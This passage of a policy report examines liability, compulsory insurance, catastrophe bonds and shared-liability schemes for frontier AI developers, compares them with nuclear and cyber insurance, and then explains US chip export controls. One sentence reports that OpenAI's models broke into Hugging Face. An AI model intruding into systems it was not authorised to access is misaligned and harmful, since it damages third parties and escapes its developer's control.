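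Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a legal limit on liability is less of a concession to them than it may seem. Trout would set the limit well above what developers could afford by themselves, so that insurance increases the total available to victims. Making only the developer liable would also help, because insurers could put all their capacity behind one company instead of spreading it over the developer and its customers. But a customer who used a model recklessly would then owe victims nothing. Trout argues that customers have less control over accidents as models become more autonomous.

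Trout estimates that raising the limit much beyond $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them take more care. That counts against a higher limit if the aim is safe innovation, but a government that wants to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities may see that reduction as the goal.

Strict liability also affects how the insurer behaves. Under the ordinary negligence standard, a developer pays only if it was careless, and courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer can then save money by preparing a good legal defence. If it insures the entire industry, it may prefer standards to stay low, as Trout acknowledges in the 2025 article. Under strict liability, a good defence and low standards help the insurer much less, and preventing accidents becomes the main way to avoid paying.

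The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the advocacy group's model bill, also proposes strict liability. The bill would apply when a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. The bill would void contracts that make another company cover the developer's liability.

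The summary mentions no liability limit and no duty to insure. The bill would therefore create the liability that insurance depends on, but it would not reduce the judgment-proof problem. In the invented example, the developer would owe $500 billion but lose only $20 billion.

### A narrow mandate and a specialised insurer

Whether compulsory insurance is useful depends on its details. Trout's 2025 article first describes a mandate that would probably fail. It would apply to many AI companies, require each to hold about $100 million of cover, and let insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would compete for this business, base their prices on claims as they came in, and exclude the worst risks. The largest developers would insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, so no outsider would scrutinise them.

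Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, with at least $2 billion of coverage each, and only against specified catastrophes. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use captives, which are insurers they own themselves, and insurers would need a high financial-strength rating.

Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the government would have to help create a supplier of larger ones. It could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government could make existing insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association. A mutual would be cheaper, since it returns surpluses to its members, and it could borrow engineers from them. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*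 (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) describes a mutual that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research.

The $2 billion row in the table suggests that the premium alone might not restrain developers much unless it is very high. Most of the restraint would have to come from the mutual's rules and inspections. But the leading developers would own the mutual, so if a new company needed its approval to get cover, and needed cover to release a model, they could keep that company out of the market. Any law that relied on a mutual would need a right of appeal and some limit on premiums for newcomers.

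A private insurer with good inspectors could also give Congress an excuse not to build up a staff of public inspectors. Trout accepts that this is a real concern, and CAISI's lack of staff makes it pressing. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout discloses a position at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the matter, but notes that the research came first and that the company did not fund it.

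### Catastrophe bonds and shared liability

Investors could supply money that insurers won't. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI, like those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes, in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the money helps pay for the damage and the investors lose it. The return each developer pays would depend on how an independent index rates its safety practices.

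Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that amount to attract investors, so the yearly cost is 10% to 14% of the sum covered. If five developers paid $10 million each, they could buy roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, particularly if regulators required the bonds for a licence.

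Defining the catastrophe that triggers a payout is difficult. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, allows a faster payout but may be a poor sign of harm. Investors may also dislike these bonds because a serious AI accident would probably lower AI share prices too. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology stocks. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, regulators would at least learn that investors consider the risk higher than developers admit.

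*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes another way to find more money. If a developer could not pay in full for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay a share based on its own riskiness, which regulators would estimate from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue.

Suppose the other companies in the invented example could together pay $200 billion. The safety measure would then save them an expected $100 million a year, which is what it costs. They would have good reason to press the developer to adopt it, or to help pay for it. The developer's own saving would still be $10 million, so the scheme depends on companies being able to inspect and influence their rivals. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that companies can agree on safety practices.

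Friedman's scheme could encourage recklessness if a developer expected others to pay for its mistakes. The simplest safeguard is to make the developer use up its own money first. Friedman hesitates to insist on this because a bankrupt developer's staff and technology might go to a less careful company or a foreign competitor.

Even with $200 billion from other developers, $280 billion of the harm would remain unpaid. Weil suggests a public backstop like the one for terrorism insurance, under which the government shares extreme losses, up to $100 billion a year in total. He also proposes punitive damages for near misses. In the example, the $380 billion left unpaid under the $100 billion policy amounts to $380 million a year in expected harm. If the developer had a near miss once every 50 years on average, damages of $19 billion each time would cost it the same amount per year, and it could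 just about pay them. The idea is attractive because near misses happen while the company and the courts still exist. But a court would have to decide how close an incident came to catastrophe, which experts might dispute for years.

### Insurers or verification organisations

Weil wants insurers to take over the job the FRONTIER Act gives to independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under most IVO proposals, developers choose and pay their assessors, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil doubts that revoking the licences of lenient IVOs would solve this, because a government with enough expertise to spot them would need IVOs much less.

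Developers would pay their insurers too, but an insurer that charges too little has to cover the shortfall when claims come in. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Under his proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. The insurers would judge the models, using their own specialists or an independent evaluator.

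Supporters of IVOs want to give companies more legal certainty. In Hyperdimensional's *putting private governance into action*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes uncertainty about how existing law will apply to AI as one of developers' biggest obstacles. A certificate that counts in court would reduce that uncertainty. Connecticut passed a law this spring for a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company defend itself but wouldn't fully protect it from liability. Insurance instead lets a developer know its premium in advance, even if it doesn't know how a court would rule.

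The weakness in Weil's argument is that catastrophes are too rare to discipline insurers. In the invented example, an insurer could charge half what it should and still have a 99% chance of going ten years without a claim, while winning customers from more careful insurers. An insurer that might face a loss far beyond its capital is judgment-proof too. Weil concedes that for such extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

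An insurer also has less reason than an IVO to tell the government what it finds. FRONTIER's IVOs would have to send their reports to officials, while an insurer's files are normally private. Trout notes that some insurers have helped customers hide information or tick boxes to avoid liability.

Weil has the better case for harms of between about $1 billion and $20 billion, because an insurer could lose a substantial sum and stay in business. Above that range, public testing matters more than insurance premiums. Congress could combine insurance with public testing by having the insurer choose and pay the evaluator and requiring the evaluator to send its full report to the government. That would stop developers from picking a lenient evaluator without leaving extreme risks to the insurance market.

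### How insurance would affect the spread of AI

The effect on diffusion depends mainly on what triggers the duty to insure. If a developer needs cover only to release a model, it can keep an uninsurable model for internal use, just as it could under an evaluation mandate. Weil proposes insuring the developer's operations as a whole, with policies renewed each year. The insurer would also have to reassess the risk whenever the developer undertook a new frontier training run, published a model's weights or discovered capabilities beyond those already evaluated. If the law also prohibited uninsured training, an insurer could prevent a model from being trained by refusing cover, so insurance would limit development as well as access.

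Requiring a separate policy for each release would encourage developers to release fewer models, with bigger jumps in capability between them. That might be worse for defenders, who would have less chance to prepare. Basing premiums on the number of users would reflect the risk of misuse better, but it would not account for accidents during testing or for the enormous harm a single criminal user can do.

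A large fixed insurance requirement would favour big companies. An annual premium of $200 million comes to $2 per user for a developer with 100 million users, but $2,000 per user for one with 100,000. Trout suggests that the required cover could rise with a developer's activity. Exempting small developers would protect competition, but they are the least able to pay for a disaster, and they will be able to train dangerous models as costs fall.

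An insurance premium would only briefly delay a well-funded newcomer. If a $200 million premium is added to the cost of a $1 billion model, and training costs fall 15-fold a year, the newcomer could afford the model about 25 days later than it would without the premium. An insurer's refusal to provide cover could delay it much longer, so the power to refuse matters more for diffusion than the price.

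An insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one could still slow deployment by charging according to the number of users or how sensitive the uses are. Trout points out that such crude pricing discourages companies from deploying models widely, even if it does nothing to make the models safer. Better risk estimates would help insurers reward safety as well. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) recommends the same exercise for severe AI risks.

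Insurance could also speed up diffusion, because a hospital or bank may hesitate to use an AI agent if nobody will cover the damage it does. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that policymakers should support AI insurance for this reason. A government that wants slower diffusion should concentrate on compulsory cover for catastrophes, which would mostly raise developers' costs, because cover for everyday errors would mostly reassure customers.

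Liability could make developers guard their model weights more closely. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if their own security was inadequate. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer with poor security would have to pay for harm done by thieves using its model, and its insurer would want to inspect its security measures.

Open-weight models would be the hardest to insure, because the developer can't withdraw the weights after an incident. An insurer would probably charge a great deal or refuse. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from open weights, including modified versions, for five years after release. An insurer selling yearly policies could decline to renew after the first year, when the weights would already be on thousands of computers. The law would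 therefore have to make developers buy five years of cover before publication, which might well amount to a ban for the most capable models.

An insurance obligation would not bind a developer that operates entirely abroad. A country can demand insurance from foreign companies that sell access to its residents, but a foreign company that only posts weights online has no local sales to block. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) uses nuclear liability rules, which direct claims to the reactor's operator and require financial cover, as a model for AI harm that crosses borders. It predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Without an agreement between states, a government could still require insurance from local companies that host foreign open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute's bill, by contrast, exempts deployers and infrastructure providers from its strict liability,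 so victims of a foreign model would have to pursue a developer that may have no assets within the court's reach.

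## What insurance has done in practice

American nuclear power comes closest to a working example of compulsory catastrophe insurance. In the 1950s, power companies largely refused to build reactors because they could not buy affordable insurance against an accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes reactor owners carry insurance and caps their liability. The scheme therefore first helped a dangerous technology spread, and it is harder to establish whether it also made the technology safer.

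### The layers of nuclear cover

US reactor owners bear all liability to the public for a nuclear accident, and after a severe release they must also give up most of their legal defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the scheme. A possible 5% surcharge brings the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion. Above that the owners owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay.

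Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims might wait over six years for the last of the money. No accident has yet cost more than the first layer covers. The most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal fees, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They also advanced living expenses to families who had left the area.

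A worse accident could easily exhaust both layers. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents they could cause.

### Did the insurers make reactors safer?

A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), sells the first layer. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes how its engineers review designs and construction, inspect plants, rate their risk and recommend ways to make accidents rarer or less harmful. *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, describes the review of new reactors as work that "quietly determines whether projects move forward".

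ANI adds a surcharge to a plant's premium if ANI's inspectors rate the plant poorly. According to Trout, these ratings correlate with reports from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and with a safety index that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body, normally keeps private. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, also reports a relationship between premiums and measures of safety.

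This is good evidence that insurers can tell a safer plant from a riskier one, but much weaker evidence that they made any plant safer. Serious incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout credits insurers with a good part of the drop. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress prepared for the NRC, instead treats falling accident indicators as a sign that the NRC's own oversight works. The insurers' effect is hard to isolate because ANI, the NRC and INPO all inspect the same plants, and because every large American reactor has to be in the scheme, which leaves researchers no uninsured plants for comparison.

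The surcharges are probably too small to explain much. The average premium for first-layer cover at a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Even if a bad inspection doubled the premium, the increase would be trivial for a large reactor that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. ANI's leverage comes instead from being the only seller of cover that owners need to operate.

Shared liability also gives owners a reason to care about one another's plants, but it probably did less to get them to inspect one another than the shock of the Three Mile Island meltdown and fear of what regulators would do next. The industry had already accepted the second layer before the accident, and it founded INPO only afterwards.

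Insurers estimated the danger of nuclear reactors more accurately than the government did. A 1981 study worked backwards from their premiums and found an implied rate of one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the government's latest estimate was one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents showed that the insurers had been closer. Some of this may have been luck, since an insurer facing an unfamiliar risk charges extra to cover its uncertainty, which raises the implied accident rate.

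### Why cyber insurers did less

In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims data to learn which defences worked and reward customers for adopting them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did little to improve security.

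They blame poor information. Companies rarely had to report cyberattacks unless personal data leaked, and attackers changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Most insurers assessed customers by questionnaire. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Insurers then set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. Insurers were unprepared for a wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

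Better assessments were available, but an insurer that insisted on them risked losing customers to one that didn't. A second essay by Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), adds that the lawyers insurers supplied after an attack did not always want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims sued. As a result, even an insurer's own claims files might not show which defences had failed.

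Both essays rely on the history of how insurers gathered information and set prices. They show that the discounts officials hoped for were mostly missing, but they don't measure the total effect of insurance on security because they don't compare attacks on insured and uninsured companies. *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), a dissertation covering nuclear power, pollution and healthcare, assembled records of more than 5,600 breaches at healthcare organisations. It concludes that insurance can improve the safety of companies working with new technologies, a modest claim that Schwarcz and Wolff could probably accept.

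Trout, who works for an AI insurer, replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to solve the information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on controls that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Such a requirement works even if the insurer can't calculate how much it reduces the risk. But many companies had other reasons to adopt multi-factor authentication, and insurers took most of two decades to reach this point.

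Defenders have a stronger case when they say that cyber insurers priced the total risk well. In 2017, WannaCry caused about $60 million in insured losses and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. Good pricing kept them in business, helped by policies that excluded or limited many catastrophes, and they didn't have to make anyone's computers safer. Allen also thinks that cyber insurance failed as a regulator, even though it succeeded as a product.

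### Catastrophes that insurers missed

Trout's case studies also cover pandemics and terrorism. Life insurers had long used past epidemics to estimate how many customers might die, and they came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income did badly because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled that they didn't.

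Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Construction projects stalled because lenders required terrorism cover, and in 2002 the government agreed to share future losses.

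Trout concludes that insurers price catastrophes well when they know they are exposed to them, and fail when they have never considered the risk. This distinction is partly hindsight, since people tend to call a risk unforeseeable after it has caused ruinous losses. Still, it closely fits AI insurance today. According to Allen, a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it.

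### Insurers retreat from AI

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a customer could lose cover because an opponent's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint. In July, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

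Insurers don't always use the exclusions they get approved. AIG obtained permission for one but said it had no current plans to apply it, and most existing business policies still seem to cover AI by default. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about uninsurable AI to prove exaggerated. They think dedicated AI policies will grow as cyber insurance did in the United States, where it went from almost nothing to a $16.5 billion business.

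Default cover is hard to rely on because customers learn what it covers only when they claim. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

A few specialists sell policies that cover AI explicitly. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered one that pays when a model falls short of an agreed standard of accuracy. Armilla covers errors, invented answers and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC covers up to $50 million and requires customers to pass a safety standard for AI agents, with outside evaluations every quarter. Supporters of regulation by insurance want insurers to set conditions like these. But these policies are for companies that sell or use AI products, and their limits are far too small to matter to a frontier developer.

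### What frontier developers can buy

OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in October 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report that Allen cites. Aon, the broker that arranged it, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that build frontier models. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives (in-house insurers).

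California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use $1 billion in damage as one threshold for a catastrophe. The table compares that figure with the largest limits on record.

| Cover | Limit | Compared with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla, per customer | $25 million | 2.5% |
| AIUC, per customer | $50 million | 5% |
| OpenAI, reported in 2025 | $300 million | 30% |
| One US nuclear site, first layer | $500 million | 50% |
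| One US nuclear accident, all layers | $16.3 billion | 16 times |

These laws set $1 billion as the minimum for a catastrophic event. Trout puts the worldwide cost of NotPetya at about $10 billion, more than 30 times OpenAI's reported coverage limit. The nuclear figures also show that insurers alone don't provide large sums, since insurers supply about 3% of the total and reactor owners promise the rest.

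Developers also limit their exposure by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's terms are similar. These caps do not apply to copyright and other intellectual property claims, but they do apply to claims over injuries, cyberattacks or discrimination. The customer then bears most of the cost, often without insurance of its own. Someone with no contract has to sue or ask the developer for compensation. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when Allen wrote.

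### A federal backstop

Allen's report for CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a backstop for catastrophic AI losses but not activate it until better data exist. The backstop would be layered like nuclear insurance. In the version the AIUC report sketches, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would add tens of billions, and the government would pay only after that, so developers and insurers would still lose heavily in a disaster. Allen prefers the nuclear model to the terrorism insurance scheme, which the AIUC report criticizes as a subsidy that has encouraged carelessness.

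The data would come from a federal database of AI incidents. Companies would have to report severe failures and could report minor ones anonymously. Allen also wants licensed verification organisations to assess AI systems for insurers. Fathom, which promotes such organisations, sponsored the research, but Schwarcz and Wolff, who have no such connection, also favour compulsory incident reports.

The nuclear second layer would be difficult to copy because so few AI companies could share the cost. Suppose five frontier developers promised $20 billion between them. Each would owe $4 billion after a catastrophe, compared with $158 million for each reactor. If they paid at the same pace as reactor owners, each would pay about $625 million a year. Large technology companies could afford this, but a younger developer might not, particularly if the accident had driven away its customers and investors.

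It would also be harder to decide when the backstop applies. A nuclear accident happens at a known place with one owner, while a defect in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Allen wants the law to define which failures qualify, how large the loss must be and which official certifies it. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing about whether a $1.4 billion loss came from an act of war. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

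### Where the conditions hold

Trout's other examples of success include workers' compensation. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines also improved over those years, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline. But they were well placed to help, because employers were clearly liable, insurers could see which machine had caused an injury, and injuries were common enough for insurers to learn quickly which precautions worked. Insurers of catastrophic risks don't have frequent claims to learn from, which is why nuclear insurers rely so heavily on inspections.

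| Condition | US nuclear power | Cyber | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is clear who owes damages | Yes | Sometimes | Mostly unsettled |
| The customer must have cover | Yes | Not generally | No |
| The insurer can inspect properly | Yes | Recently, in part | Not routinely |
| One insurer covers the industry | Yes | No | No |
| The danger changes slowly | Yes | No | No |

Congress could create most of these conditions for frontier AI. A law could settle liability, require cover and give the insurer access. There are also few developers, so an insurer could inspect them all, which no cyber insurer could do with its customers. But a law could not stop the technology from changing between inspections. A reactor inspected this year will be much the same next year, whereas a developer may have replaced its best model before a yearly policy expires. Cyber risk has also changed quickly. Gallagher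 Re, a reinsurance broker, estimates that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from over two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

Gallagher Re also found that insurers can't evaluate frontier models that developers restrict to a small group, and so must "price uncertainty rather than risk". An insurer covering the developer would need access to its withheld models, including those used only inside the company.

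Insurers also tend to focus on the losses they expect to pay for. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure* explains that the pool's engineers took an interest in workers' routine radiation exposure as claims over it became more likely. AI insurers now face lawsuits over copyright, defamation and bad advice. Left to themselves, they will probably become good at preventing such lawsuits, but much less good at stopping a model from helping to make a pathogen.

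### Two ways insurance can slow the spread of AI

An insurer's refusal to cover an activity can stop it if someone checks for insurance. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off most of the world's tankers from liability insurance if they carried Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so shipowners refused the cargoes and Iran's exports fell sharply, though other sanctions also contributed. By contrast, a developer can train and release a frontier AI model without showing anyone proof of insurance, and there is no public case of an insurer delaying such a release or changing its terms.

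Businesses that use AI are more exposed to the insurers' retreat, because their customers and lenders often ask for proof of cover. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries by the Geneva Association, an industry think tank, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks. Allen expects AI adoption to slow if exclusions spread at the next renewals. This forecast is plausible, especially for small companies that can't absorb a large claim, but the survey measured demand for insurance, not how many companies had given up on AI for lack of it. At Lloyd's, the London insurance market, 86% of underwriters expect their customers to use more AI over the next two to three years.

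Slower adoption of this kind would also do little to limit dangerous capabilities. It would keep AI agents out of some hospitals and accounting firms, but the models would still be on sale, and criminals could use them without liability insurance. It could even hurt defenders if a company delayed using AI to find flaws in its own software because its insurer had excluded AI from coverage. The main benefit would be fewer ordinary accidents. Developers would lose some revenue, which might slow the next training run slightly if investors didn't make up the difference.

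Governments can push in the other direction, as China is doing. In March 2026, four Chinese agencies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priority sectors and a national system of reserves to support it. Allen reports that Chinese technology insurance premiums grew about 44% in 2025, against 7.4% for the whole insurance industry. Allen's proposed backstop has a similar purpose. For it to also restrain frontier developers, Congress would have to make the protection conditional on inspections and safety standards, as the nuclear scheme does with its licences.

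## How chip export controls work

Evaluation mandates and insurance obligations bind developers that a government can fine or sue. A Chinese company that trains its models in China can largely ignore American versions of both. But it still needs chips, and US export law covers nearly all of the best ones, including those made in Taiwan.

### Why governments control chips

Hardware is easier to control than model weights, which can be sent across a border in minutes, or methods, which researchers carry in their heads. A large training run needs whole buildings of hardware, and very few companies supply the key parts. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers outside China use for training. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them with lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced of these machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron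 supply almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

Developers also need chips after training, to serve customers and run AI agents. A shortage therefore limits both how capable a foreign model is and how many people can use it.

The United States controls exports of chips made in Taiwan through its foreign direct product rules. These apply US export law to a foreign-made product if it derives from certain American technology or comes from a factory that relies on American equipment, as practically every advanced chip factory does.

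### The performance formula

An exporter first has to work out whether a chip is powerful enough to need a licence. The current tests come from an October 2023 rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying speed by bit length makes the speeds comparable. The exporter uses whichever bit length gives the highest result. It must also use the speed for ordinary calculations. This is often half the speed Nvidia advertises, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers.

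The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. A chip falls under the controls if it meets any row of this table.

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

For the lower band, an exporter can sometimes notify the government in advance instead of applying for a licence. The controls cover chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, only if their TPP is at least 4,800.

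Nvidia's H100 and H20 show how the formula works. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market as a slower version of the H100 that falls below the 2023 thresholds. Both chips have a processor of 814 mm².

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Result | Upper band | Below both bands |

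The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the threshold for the upper band. The H20's TPP falls 32 points below the threshold for the lower band.

The performance density threshold makes it harder for designers to avoid the rules by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. An eighth of an H100 would have a TPP of only 1,979, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would stay in the upper band. A tenth of an H100, with a TPP of 1,583, would escape the rules, but a training cluster would need ten times as many of these chips as H100s, and connecting them would waste a lot of time and energy.

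The formula leaves out memory. The H20 can move data in and out of memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a chip is running a trained model. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China because of the chip's memory and connection speeds. A company that designs a chip just under the published thresholds therefore still can't be sure it will be allowed to sell it to China.

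### One sale, step by step

Suppose an American company wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Malaysia. Because the chips are in the upper band, whether the sale needs a licence depends on the destination. The rules require a licence for China, Russia, several Gulf states and many other countries. Since 19 November 2026 they have also required one for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips unusually likely to be diverted. The requirement for these five does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller meets reporting conditions. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

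The seller must also find out who the buyer is. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese, because the rules go by where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Selling to a buyer on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations that raise security concerns, requires a licence for a much wider range of goods.

If the sale needs a licence, officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Officials will almost certainly reject an application under a presumption of denial, but under case-by-case review they weigh the particular buyer, use and safeguards.

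Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to export the most powerful chips to China under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000. Exporters must also have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and they can send China no more than half the amount of a product that they supply to American customers.

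The duties continue after delivery. The Malaysian buyer would need another licence to send the chips on to China, and would have to follow any conditions on the original one. Both sides must keep records, and American officials may ask to see the chips. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### How the rules changed

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections, and legally sold them in China. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection-speed test and added one for performance density. Its officials described the change as reinforcing the 2022 controls, but by making it they also effectively conceded that Nvidia had easily designed around them.

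In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to regulate AI chip sales worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have let 18 close allies buy chips freely, kept China and other adversaries cut off, and capped sales to all other countries. The standard cap for a country was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

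The Diffusion Rule would also have required exporters to get a licence before sending most countries the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. The requirement would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time a developer released a more powerful open-weight model than the previous best.

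Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chipmakers and allied governments had objected to the caps, which applied even to countries such as Switzerland and Poland. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, when it also removed the export category for model weights.

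### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent access to chips that exporters could not legally sell to it. BIS had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Engineers in Beijing could use restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre because no chip entered China.

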